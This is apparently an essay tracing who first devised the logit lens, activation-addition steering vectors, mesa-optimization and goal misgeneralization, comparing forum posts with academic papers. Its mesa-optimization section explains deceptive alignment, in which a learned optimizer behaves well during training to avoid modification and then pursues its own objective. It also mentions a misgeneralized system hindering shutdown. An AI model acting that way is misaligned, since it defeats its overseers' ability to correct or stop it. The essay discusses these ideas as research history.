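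They went well beyond the logit lens. Because multiplication by the matrix can be split over a sum, they could decode each value separately and see which words it made more or less likely. Graduate students looked for themes among the top 30 words for each of a sample of values. In GPT-2, they matched 37 percent of the top words to a theme, compared with 16 percent for random lists of numbers. One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Giving ten values more weight cut the toxic language in GPT-2's output by almost half.

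### Borrowed or reinvented?

The dates are consistent with borrowing but don't favour it by much. Four months is more than enough time to read a post and apply its method, which is a matrix multiplication. But the decoding step is only one part of the 2020 paper, for which experts also annotated the 25 texts that most strongly triggered each of 160 keys. The project could have begun before August, and the decoding step could still have come from the post partway through.

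The details favour independent invention. Geva and colleagues used a different model, decoded weights before they decoded outputs, and used none of the post's vocabulary. That last difference proves little by itself, but their framework of keys and values comes from earlier academic work on neural memory, which they cite. Decoding fits naturally into that framework, since anyone who thinks of a value as stored information will want to translate it into words.

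A remark about their own method is better evidence that they didn't know the forum post. They wrote that converting values into words "assumes (naïvely)" that all the model's layers use the same numerical code. Their results suggested that some middle layers do use a code close to that of the upper layers. They called this finding non-trivial and left it for future work. The forum post had already shown the same thing in GPT-2 and proposed an explanation. Citing it would have helped them, since it supported the assumption they were worried about. They may have known the post and thought it would not impress a referee, but the simpler explanation is that they didn't know about it.

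The step was also short. Kao and colleagues had already taken it in a paper on the most studied language model of the time, and the 2020 paper doesn't credit them for it either. Since an ordinary preprint went uncredited along with the forum post, the omissions look less like academic snobbery than a belief that the step was too obvious to need a source.

Anyone can read LessWrong, so the authors could have seen the post, but so could every other researcher. Evidence that an author had read it, such as a comment under the post, would make borrowing more likely. Without such evidence, independent invention seems considerably more likely than borrowing for the 2020 paper.

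The 2022 paper, however, appeared 19 months after the post, and by then forum readers had publicly compared the group's method with the logit lens. A thorough search should have turned up the post. That isn't evidence of borrowing, since the group could build on its own earlier paper. If its members learned of the post after 2020, they should have cited it as the earlier work, even though they hadn't taken the idea from it.

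### What was wrong with the lens

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2 but much less well on other models, and its inventor was among the first to report this. In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a second notebook that tried the method on more models, including GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. According to Belrose and colleagues, he found that the lens extracted little useful information from GPT-Neo, and he tried to fix this by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation. They found that this helped only partly, since the extended lens still gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 on a version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights.

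They also found failures in two models from 2022, BLOOM and the smallest version of OPT. In more than half the layers of both, the lens's top word was often the word the model had just read. Kao and colleagues had seen this in BERT, but according to the post it almost never happened in GPT-2, so the post had generalised from a favourable case.

Even where the lens gave sensible words, it was biased. An unbiased reading of a middle layer may be wrong about a particular word, but averaged over many texts it should give each word the same probability as the final layer does. Belrose and colleagues measured the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. For most layers of GPT-Neo it was about 4 to 5 bits, which means that the lens gave the words the final layer favours roughly 16 to 32 times too little probability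 on average. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small model and a much larger one from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

They traced part of the problem to what they called representational drift. The model's numerical code changes gradually from layer to layer, so the output matrix can misread an early layer as if it were a late one. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the activations into the code that the final calculation expects:

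tuned lens at layer *k* = logit lens(*A*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*ₖ)

Here *A*ₖ is a matrix and *b*ₖ is a list of numbers. A short training run adjusts both, without changing the language model, until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. For the largest GPT-2, *A*ₖ would contain about 2.6 million numbers, whereas a traditional probe that learned its own output matrix would need about 80 million. On models with up to 20 billion weights, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better at every layer.

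The tuned lens loses some of the logit lens's appeal because it is a trained probe. Belrose and colleagues trained it to match the model's own predictions rather than the correct next words, which reduced the risk that it would learn things the model had not. They also checked that the features it relied on affected the model's output.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" credited the forum post prominently. It said that nostalgebraist "introduced" the logit lens, cited both his 2020 post and his 2021 follow-up, and named its own method after his. It also cited a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky when explaining why a biased lens is a problem, so its authors knew the forums' literature. It listed the 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues, and another from the same year by Guy Dar and others, among the works that had used the logit lens to interpret a model's weights. A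 reader who learns the history from this paper will credit the post for a step that Geva and colleagues credited to their own work.

Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens, noted that Din and others had proposed a similar method at the same time. They promised to compare the two in later work.

### Who gets the credit now

Some teaching material now credits the logit lens to nostalgebraist's post. Lei (2025), in *Foundation Model Frontiers*, a set of seminar slides from LMU Munich, explains the 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues and then introduces the logit lens as a tool "First used in nostalgebraist (2020)".

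| Work | Date | What the authors decode into words | Source they give for the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kao and colleagues | January 2020 | Activations at every layer of BERT | None; they present it as new |
| nostalgebraist | August 2020 | Activations at the layers of GPT-2 | None; he had not seen it elsewhere |
| Geva and colleagues | December 2020 | Feed-forward weights and outputs | None |
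| Geva and colleagues | March 2022 | Activations at any layer, and feed-forward weights | Their group's previous paper |
| Belrose and colleagues | 2023 | Activations, after a trained translation | nostalgebraist's 2020 post and 2021 follow-up |
| Lei | June 2025 | Explains the method to students | nostalgebraist's 2020 post |

The name has also lasted. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a newer method, the J-lens, which has to be fitted on sample text. They published their paper on a website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (August 2026) cites it alongside conference papers. Researchers evidently do cite work published on the web when they think it matters.

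The reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and preferred the J-lens to the logit lens for practical use. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reported that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2, the model for which nostalgebraist devised the logit lens. Even the J-lens's best configuration was roughly 100 times worse. GPT-2 may be unusually easy for the logit lens, as the trouble with GPT-Neo suggests. Six years after nostalgebraist's post, the logit lens is still the standard comparison and still goes by the name he gave it.

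Kao and colleagues have the better grievance. A later commenter under the original post wrote that their paper "invents essentially the same technique" a few months earlier, and asked people who cite the post to consider citing the paper too. The commenter also guessed that the post was the most cited LessWrong post in academic literature. Accounts by Lei and by Belrose and colleagues start the method's history with the post. This is defensible if the logit lens means reading a model's unfinished next-word predictions. If it means applying the output layer to earlier layers, Kao and colleagues came first and the forum post has received their credit.

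## Who first steered language models by adding to their activations?

In May 2023 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner and four collaborators published a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum describing activation addition, a method that changes a language model's activations, whereas the logit lens only reads them. Credit for activation addition is harder to settle than credit for the logit lens, because several groups published similar methods within about seven months and readers argued about earlier work in the post's comments.

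### How activation addition works

To make GPT-2 write more lovingly, someone can run it on two short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations at one layer. Subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations gives a steering vector. They then run the model on the text they want it to continue, add the vector to the activations at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model's weights don't change.

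The team expanded the post into a preprint in August 2023. The calculation in *Activation Addition*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, comes to this:

new activations = *h* + *c* × (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Here *h* stands for the activations for the user's text at the chosen layer, and *h*₊ and *h*₋ for the activations of the two contrasting prompts at that layer. The coefficient *c* sets how strongly to steer and is typically between 3 and 15. The software pads the shorter prompt with spaces so that both prompts have the same number of tokens.

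Their main example is a vector for weddings. They subtracted the activations for a blank space from the activations for "weddings" and added the result at layer 16 of the largest GPT-2, with a coefficient of 1. To test how much the choice of layer matters, they added the vector at each of the 48 layers in turn and collected 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each. The share of continuations containing a wedding-related word rose from about 2 percent without the vector to more than 90 percent with it at layer 6, the best layer. The vector also improved the model's predictions of real web pages about weddings, while its predictions of other pages stayed about as good as before.

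In a simplified example from the post, GPT-2 keeps one number per token instead of 1,600. The model reads the prompt "wedding" as two tokens, a marker that opens every text and the word itself, with activations of −10 and 36. Using these to steer the text "I love dogs" with a coefficient of 1 adds −10 to the opening marker's activation and 36 to that of "I". With a coefficient of 2, the additions are −20 and 72. The activations for "love" and "dogs" don't change at the layer where the numbers are added, but later layers carry information forward from "I" to the words after it.

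It is odd that adding activations from one run to another works, since most programs would produce rubbish if someone did the same with their intermediate results. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, with a coefficient of 10 at layer 20, was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to, yet GPT-2 still wrote sentences, and they were angrier. Adding a random vector of the same size changed stray details but left the text about as coherent as before. In one case, GPT-2 began calling Shrek "she".

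The team also reported failures. They tried for about an hour to find a vector that made GPT-2 write French, without success. They couldn't make the model follow a conditional rule, such as shouting whenever it mentions a goose. A wedding vector wrecked the text at a coefficient of 100, while the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000, and they didn't know why. They said they had picked the best of three continuations for most of their examples and the best of 30 for the one that opened the post.

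Subtracting a second prompt's activations may matter less than the team thought. They had found that pairs of prompts worked better than a single prompt. In a blind test, a reader compared adding the activations for "Love" with adding the difference between "Love" and "Hate", both multiplied by five. The reader judged the single prompt more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times, and found the two equally coherent. The team replied that their evidence came from early testing and that they had no experiment to cite, but their preprint still reported that a single prompt was less effective.

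### What the team claimed to have done first

Turner's team credited two earlier papers with being the first to steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations.

In 2022 Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters froze the weights of a small GPT-2 and searched for a vector that would make it write one particular sentence. They searched by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to set a model's weights in training. They called these vectors steering vectors, and found that adding and subtracting them could turn a negative sentence into a positive one. In April 2023 Evan Hernandez, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas used learned vectors to change what a larger model, GPT-J, wrote about particular facts.

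The team claimed to be the first to do this without using optimization to search for a vector. They compute theirs by running the model once on each prompt and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

They gave two reasons why the difference matters. Subtraction makes experiments much faster, since a new idea for a vector takes minutes to try. It also reveals more about the model. A search can find a peculiar vector that happens to produce the right output, but if plain subtraction works, the model must already represent something like "more loving" as a consistent direction in its activations.

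One reader offered a possible precedent, their own 2022 conference paper, which built a "type vector" from words in a model's vocabulary and used it to signal what type of answer the model should give. The comment is too brief to show whether that vector was added in the middle of the model, as Turner's was. Neither of the post's main critics named an earlier paper that had steered a language model by plain subtraction of activations. The narrow claim seems to have survived, though it depends on how thorough the search for earlier work was.

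### Older versions of the same arithmetic

The subtraction itself was at least ten years old. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and others trained a simple network that gave each word a list of numbers, and found that the lists obeyed a rough arithmetic:

queen ≈ king + (woman − man)

Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" resembles arithmetic on word embeddings, so the team tested whether the two were equivalent. They subtracted the row for "Calm" from the row for "Anger" in GPT-2's embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, and added the difference at layer 20. The text became hardly any angrier. When they instead took the difference from the activations just before layer 2, the text sometimes became angry, but less reliably than with the normal vector. The layers between the embedding table and layer 20 evidently contributed something that word arithmetic lacks.

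Research on images came closer. In 2015 Anders Larsen and others found directions inside an image generator that corresponded to visible features of a face. In 2016 Tom White described a "smile vector", calculated by subtracting the average internal code of faces without smiles from that of smiling faces. He noted that each group needs equal numbers of men and women, or the vector also makes a face look less masculine. Activation addition applies the same method to text, using one pair of prompts instead of two averages. Turner's team cited both papers.

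Researchers also worked on controllable text generation, which means getting a language model to write on a given topic or in a given tone. Plug and Play Language Models, by Sumanth Dathathri and others (2019), uses a small classifier to estimate whether the text has the desired quality. The method steers the model by working backwards from the classifier's output to adjust the model's activations as it writes, which requires extra computation for every piece of text.

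The relative that caused the most trouble was task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and others published in December 2022. They trained a model further on some task and subtracted its old weights from its new ones:

new weights = *w* + λ × (*w* after training − *w* before training)

Here λ serves as the coefficient. Adding the difference gives a model the skill, and subtracting it removes a tendency, such as writing toxic text. The formula has the same form as Turner's, but it applies to the weights, and every vector needs its own training run.

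The team had also used the operation on a different kind of network. Earlier in 2023, Turner, Lisa Thiergart and Peli Grietzer studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse behave roughly as if the cheese weren't there. It is therefore plausible that the 2023 post grew out of the team's own work.

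### The argument under the post

The first reactions were positive. Thomas Kwa, a reader, called the work the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, though he later ranked a standard training method above it for practical results.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was less happy. He asked whether posts like this could have fuller sections on related work, since empirical papers normally discuss ten or more earlier papers. He had looked for the task arithmetic paper and assumed the team had left it out, then found one sentence about it in a footnote.

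Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that he had counted about ten works. Hendrycks had mistaken a break in the middle of the section for its end. He accepted the correction but kept his objection, saying that the papers after the break were much older and that the most important recent one got one sentence in a footnote.

He worried more about the forum's readers. He had seen a good number of papers in the past year that steered models by arithmetic on their internals, and he suspected that many people on LessWrong had seen none, so the post would look newer to them than it was. If a group with no particular interest in catastrophic risk had published a similar idea months earlier, he asked, what did the excitement show about the forum's ability to notice progress that nobody had posted there? This is the older complaint about credit, that forum writers rediscover what academics have already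 found, raised by someone who publishes in both places.

One participant answered that task arithmetic needs many training steps on a lot of data, whereas activation addition needs no training and almost no data. Hendrycks asked whether activation addition performed worse, and said that a referee would want the comparison. The other participant agreed that it was sensible to ask for a direct test, for example on reducing toxic text.

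They also disagreed about dates. The participant pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since the autumn of 2022, before Ilharco's paper. Hendrycks replied that priority is usually dated from when a paper of normal length first appears on arXiv. Otherwise, he thought, people would race to publish snippets before doing careful work.

A second critic said they couldn't tell whether the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, and that a paragraph Turner had added didn't help. Turner answered that the work was very different and proposed a clearer paragraph, which explained that his method adds to activations and doesn't change the weights. The critic replied that there is one idea, controlling a model by modifying its activations or weights, and that researchers can vary how they use it. They can learn a direction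 or get it by averaging, apply it to weights or activations, and work with text or images. The critic thought Turner's team had adapted "well-explored ideas" to a use it cared about, and that calling this a new way of interacting with language models could mislead people.

The critic added that averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent, and for a simple classifier this is right. Suppose a standard logistic classifier starts with all its weights at zero and sees equally many positive and negative examples. Its first training step changes the weights in this direction:

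(average of positive examples) − (average of negative examples)

With one example of each kind, this is exactly "Love" minus "Hate". The equivalence is weaker for Subramani's search, the method Turner's team most wanted to distinguish from their own. That search takes many steps and aims to make the model write a chosen sentence, not to tell two kinds of text apart.

Turner explained that he had moved the related work out of the main text to get readers to the results sooner, which had left some of it in footnotes. As the argument went on, he gathered it into an appendix, added the paragraph on task arithmetic, and later added subheadings. By his count, the appendix cited 14 papers. He told the second critic that he had written it keeping in mind the critic's own complaint that LessWrong posts often have unclear or missing sections on prior work. The team thanked the second critic and expected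 the comment to improve both the post and the coming paper.

The critics had the stronger case on tone. The post summarized earlier work carefully, but its conclusion called the technique "brand new", and a reader who skipped the appendix would have believed that. On substance the team had a point, because searching for a steering vector and computing one by subtraction reveal different things about a model. A similar argument broke out in 2024 over a forum post about how models refuse requests.

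### The papers that came close behind

On 6 June 2023, a few weeks after the post, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard released *Inference-Time Intervention*, a preprint with a very similar method. They wanted to know why a model gives a false answer when its activations seem to contain the true one. They worked with LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

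They looked inside each layer at its attention heads, the parts that move information from one token to another. From TruthfulQA they made 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false, and trained a probe on every head to tell the two apart. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one was right 83.3 percent of the time. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and added the following to the output of each one, every time the model produced a token:

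addition = α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction that separates true answers from false ones in that head, σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

Li and colleagues considered two main ways to choose θ. They could use the probe's weights, or they could subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones. The second is Turner's subtraction with many examples instead of one pair, so the methods do overlap, although Li and colleagues' method needs labelled data and a probe to choose the heads.

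Li and colleagues cited the forum post in their related work section, which mentions "hand-selected" steering vectors as previous work alongside Subramani's trained ones. The entry in their reference list gives the post's title but no website, shortens Monte MacDiarmid's name to "M, M.", and misspells Thiergart's. It looks like a late addition, which would fit the dates. The group credited other forum work too, citing an Alignment Forum post about how recent models scored on TruthfulQA and a post by the researcher Fabien Roger, whose technique they used for one of their charts.

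They probably didn't get the method from Turner, though. A few weeks is a short time to train the probes, run the comparisons and write the paper. Kenneth Li, the first author, had already published work on a network trained on the board game Othello, and the group cited that work as an example of editing activations. They traced the general idea to Plug and Play Language Models, and connected the difference between averages to a transformation used in image style transfer.

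Turner and colleagues agreed, writing in their August preprint that the Harvard group had "independently developed a similar method". Forum authors would gain from having inspired a successful paper, so this statement goes against their interest and deserves weight. By the usual tests, this is about as clear as cases of independent invention get. The work was concurrent, and the later authors cited the earlier ones anyway.

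Hendrycks's rule about dates counts only the first full paper, which gives priority to Li and colleagues at Harvard, because their preprint came out in June and Turner's in August. That result is strange, because the Harvard group itself treated the May forum post as earlier work.

In October 2023 Andy Zou and others published *Representation Engineering*, a set of techniques for finding and using directions in a model's activations. One technique takes the differences between pairs of activations and finds the direction along which those differences vary most. That same month Eric Todd and others described function vectors. They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads while a model read worked examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and found that adding the average could make the model perform the task in a different text. In November Sheng Liu and others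 proposed in-context vectors, also extracted from a model's activations on worked examples. In December Nina Rimsky, Turner and others introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages Turner's difference over many pairs of prompts.

By October 2024, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues had revised their preprint and renamed it *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. In the new version, they wrote that both representation engineering and in-context vectors had "followed" their work.

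| Work | First public | Where the vector comes from | Relation to Turner's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subramani and others | May 2022 | A search for each sentence | Turner's team credited it |
| Hernandez and others | April 2023 | Training on facts | Turner's team credited it |
| Turner's forum post | May 2023 | Subtraction, one pair of prompts | |
| Li and colleagues | June 2023 | Probes or averages, from labelled answers | They cite the post as previous work; Turner and colleagues call theirs independent |
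| Turner and colleagues' preprint | August 2023 | Subtraction, one pair of prompts | Expands the post |
| Representation engineering | October 2023 | Main direction among many differences | Turner and colleagues place it after theirs |
| Function vectors | October 2023 | Average output of some attention heads | Turner and colleagues' 2024 section on related work leaves it out |
| In-context vectors | November 2023 | Activations for worked examples | Turner and colleagues place it after theirs |
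| Contrastive activation addition | December 2023 | Subtraction, average of many pairs | Turner is a co-author |

"Followed" can mean only that a paper came later, and Turner and colleagues did not write that either group had taken the idea from them. *Representation Engineering* appeared about two months after the August preprint, close enough for a referee to call the two concurrent. But it appeared about five months after the May post, long enough to read the post and use it. Whether the work was concurrent therefore depends on whether the post counts as a publication. In any case, a project the size of *Representation Engineering* had probably started before August, and the word2vec and image papers were available to everyone.

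Function vectors look like a separate discovery. Todd's group was studying how a model learns a task from a few examples, not how to make it write about weddings, and it derived its vectors from attention heads instead of pairs of prompts. Some of the people behind activation addition continued that work under the name contrastive activation addition.

### Credit in later papers

The forum team's account of its predecessors changed between versions. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues used the name "activation engineering" for steering a model by modifying its activations, and wrote that Subramani's and Hernandez's groups had "pioneered" it. In the October 2024 version, they wrote that they had introduced activation engineering themselves, by unifying earlier literature. They still described what each earlier paper had done, but someone who reads only the opening pages will give Turner's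 team more credit for the general approach than the team claimed in 2023.

Turner and colleagues became more generous on another point. Both versions contain a table that sorts steering methods by how researchers obtain the vector. In 2023 the Harvard method had its own row. In 2024 they put it in the same row as activation addition, under differences between prompt pairs, so they evidently now saw the two methods as more similar.

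The later version also includes part of the comparison Hendrycks had asked for. The researchers tested how much steering reduces toxic text from OPT, an open Meta model with 6.7 billion weights. The average toxicity score was 0.134 without steering, 0.112 with activation addition, and 0.122 with the best competing method. They left out methods that retrain the model because they wanted to compare only lighter interventions. That excluded task arithmetic, the competing method that had started the argument in May 2023.

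By 2025 other researchers were treating these methods as one family. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, tested steering methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. A language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while a steering vector made by subtracting average activations scored 0.239. The same subtraction was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept, so these directions do carry information about the concept, even though adding them controls a model much less well than prompting does.

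For the general technique of adding a fixed vector to activations, Wu and colleagues cited seven papers, with Zou's first, Li's second and Turner's third. They dated Turner's 2024, so they meant the preprint and not the forum post. They were willing to cite forums, since their references include two Alignment Forum posts by other people, with the forum named as the place of publication. Once the preprint existed, it was the natural thing to cite, and the same team still got the credit. Brauner had advised forum authors that a preprint establishes whose contribution something is, and Turner's preprint did that here.

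They also used "activation addition" as an ordinary term. When they explained how they apply a vector, they wrote that the operation is "simple activation addition" and gave no source for the phrase. One of the lead authors, Zhengxuan Wu, did the same a few months later. In Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), a blog post about the cost of such methods, he described a steering vector as a "rank-1 activation addition", meaning that it adds a multiple of one fixed direction:

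Φ(*h*) = *h* + α*w*

This is Turner's formula with the subtraction already done. The terms "steering vector", from Subramani's academic paper, and "activation addition", from the forum, have both spread well beyond the people who coined them.

The most doubtful credit in *AxBench* is for using the difference between two averages as a steering vector. Wu and colleagues attributed this method to a paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which first appeared in October 2023. Li's group had described the same calculation in June 2023, Turner's team had used a one-pair version in May, and White had made his smile vector in 2016. Wu and colleagues cited the papers by Li and Turner a few pages earlier, so they concealed nothing. They probably named the paper whose version they had in mind when they wrote their code. But a student who looks up where the method came from will find Marks and Tegmark,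 and the earlier authors, both in universities and on the forum, will lose a little credit.

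## Were mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization taken from the forums?

Mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization describe ways that training can go wrong. Unlike the logit lens and activation addition, which are short calculations, they have no formula to look for in later papers, so the evidence consists mostly of names, examples and reference lists. That evidence is unusually extensive because many of the people who developed the two ideas wrote forum posts and research papers at the same time.

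### What mesa-optimization means

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues presented "mesa-optimization" as their own term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They took "mesa" from an article that proposed it as the opposite of "meta", and they cited the article.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" begins with a strict definition of an optimizer: a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition, a program that examines thousands of chess moves and plays the best-scoring one is an optimizer. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because, although a person searched for a design that keeps water in, the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

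Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure that searches for good weights the base optimizer, and the objective it works on the base objective. The weights it finds could make the network run a search of its own. The network is then a mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it scores its options is the mesa-objective. Unlike the base objective, which programmers write, the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good results during training.

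Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that sought red things instead of doors would have earned the same reward in every training maze. If the trained agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects.

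They called making the mesa-objective match the base objective "inner alignment", and making the base objective match what the programmers want "outer alignment". They were particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer works out what the base objective is and scores well on it during training so that training doesn't change the mesa-optimizer. Once that threat has gone, it pursues its own objective. They had no example of this, and they described their work as speculative.

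The preprint is dated 11 June 2019, and the team published the same material as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum at about the same time. Anyone using the idea therefore had a conventional paper to cite from the start, so the question of whether a forum post counts as a publication never came up.

### Where the idea came from

The worry about mesa-optimization is older than the term. Yudkowsky's *Optimization daemons*, an article on the explanation website Arbital, uses natural selection as its main example. Natural selection optimized DNA for reproduction, and in one case it produced brains that do their own optimizing, at first for goals that fit well with reproduction. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital article to about 2016. It also records that Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on SL4, an older mailing list, and that Jessica Taylor wrote two posts on the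 subject while she worked at MIRI.

Hubinger and colleagues use the same example, which they call an evocative analogy that wouldn't live up to intense scrutiny. In it, evolution is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and people who decide not to have children are acting on objectives other than evolution's.

They cited the Arbital article in a footnote, and said they hoped to replace its vocabulary because "daemon" suggested something too much like a person. They also cited several pieces by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, including a 2016 post on his own blog and a question he asked on LessWrong in 2018. The post argued that an idealised predictor that weighs all possible programs could fall under the influence of programs with goals of their own. The question was whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a daemon. Christiano also commented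 on drafts. Wei Dai and Taylor don't appear in the reference list.

The idea developed partly on the forums and partly elsewhere, among much the same people. Christiano asked his question on LessWrong, and Taylor's two posts appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a predecessor of the Alignment Forum. Wei Dai wrote on a mailing list, Yudkowsky on a separate website, and Christiano, in 2016, on his personal blog.

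Academic researchers had come close to the idea of mesa-optimization through work on meta-learning. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz et al. trained one network to do the job of gradient descent for another. The same year, Jane Wang et al. and Yan Duan et al. trained networks with memory on many different tasks. The networks handled new tasks without any change to their weights, and both groups concluded that the networks were running a learning procedure of their own.

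Hubinger and colleagues cite all three papers, and say that meta-learning seemed to have come closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research. They think the difference is that in most meta-learning, the designers set optimizing as the task. Mesa-optimization can happen on any task, whenever training selects a network that searches because it does better than one that doesn't. A sceptic could call this a small step from the work of Wang and Duan, whose networks also learned to learn without a programmer writing the procedure. But Hubinger and colleagues added the safety question of what the inner objective will be and whether it will match the training objective.

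### The word moves into research on transformers

By 2023 the term "mesa-optimization" had reached research that has little to do with safety. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, who worked at Google and ETH Zürich, wanted to explain in-context learning. This is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changes to its weights. The group had proposed in an earlier paper, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), that the model does this by running something like a training procedure as it processes the prompt.

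To test this, they trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences generated by simple mathematical rules. They suspected that the trained model builds a little prediction rule for each sequence. In the simplest case, the rule says that the next item is the current item multiplied by a number Φ, and the model chooses Φ to make this quantity small:

*L*(Φ) = ½(*s*₂ − Φ*s*₁)² + ½(*s*₃ − Φ*s*₂)² + …

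Suppose the items seen so far, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent raises Φ by the step size times (2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 8 × 4), which is 42 times the step size. With a step size of 0.05, Φ becomes 2.1 and the prediction for the next item is 16.8. The value that minimises *L* exactly is 42 ÷ (1 + 4 + 16) = 2, which gives a prediction of 16.

von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer can carry out one such step, provided each token's numbers include the previous item as well as the current one. They also proved that a stack of many layers can approximate the exact answer. They then looked inside trained models for signs of this. The inputs contained only the current item, but after training, a simple probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first layer. So the model had learned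 to arrange its numbers in the way the theory required. All of this was on artificial data, and they limit their conclusion to the settings they studied.

They cite the 2019 preprint twice in their opening pages, once with the phrase "Following the terminology of". That phrase is accurate, since they took little more than the name. Their theory came from their own earlier experiments and from academic work on meta-learning, and their results would have been the same if they had called the mechanism something else.

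The transformer researchers use "mesa-optimization" more narrowly than Hubinger and colleagues, who were mainly thinking of a system that chooses among plans and actions. In the transformer experiments, the model chooses among values of Φ, and its inner objective is the squared error of its predictions on the sequence so far. That is nearly the same as the objective the researchers trained it on, so the two can hardly conflict in the way that worried Hubinger and colleagues in 2019.

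The usage fits most of the original definition, which counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters. It may not meet the requirement that the system represent its objective explicitly, because an attention layer can perform the arithmetic that lowers *L* without computing *L* itself.

Other papers have adopted the narrower sense. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024), from Renmin University of China, uses "mesa-optimizer" for a transformer that in effect optimizes an inner objective as it processes its input. It proves that a one-layer model learns to take one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not. A review of open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), has a subsection on whether in-context learning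 is due to mesa-optimization. It concludes that transformers can mesa-optimize on simple tasks in controlled experiments, but that it isn't clear whether training on ordinary language produces this behavior.

These papers credit the 2019 team for the term "mesa-optimization" but leave out part of what the team meant by it. Someone who first sees the term there could take it for a theory about how chatbots learn from examples.

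### A short note about two kinds of failure

Goal misgeneralization has a longer history. One sentence in the June 2019 preprint already contained the core idea, that a system's capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective did not. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the preprint's five authors, devoted a note to the idea, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), which he posted on the Alignment Forum on 30 August. He explained that he had worked out the framing with three of his co-authors and that it hadn't fit naturally into the preprint.

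Researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, how well a system keeps working when conditions change. Mikulik suggested using two, because a system can fail in a new situation in two ways. Its capabilities may not carry over, so that it simply breaks, or it may competently pursue an objective other than the intended one. He thought the second failure was generally more dangerous, since a capable system might hinder attempts to shut it down. In his view, more robustness therefore isn't always better, and it might be preferable for some systems to "get totally confused" in new situations. He noted that Christiano had made a similar distinction between benign and malign failures.

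He admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities. In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader proposed inferring a goal from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system to pursue that goal, and measuring how much training it needs to match the original.

Two proposals for experiments appeared on the Alignment Forum within a month of the note. On 23 September Hubinger suggested ways of studying inner alignment empirically, including one with mazes. Three days later Matthew Barnett proposed a game with keys and chests, in which an agent might learn to value keys for their own sake. In November 2020 Hubinger called the competent failure a failure of "objective robustness".

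### The CoinRun experiment

The experiments followed in May 2021 in a preprint by Koch, Langosco and colleagues, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The group had met through AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to start safety research. A revised version appeared at ICML in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Lauro Langosco was first author, and his co-authors included David Krueger, an academic who had joined after the first preprint. Later papers cite this version as Langosco et al.

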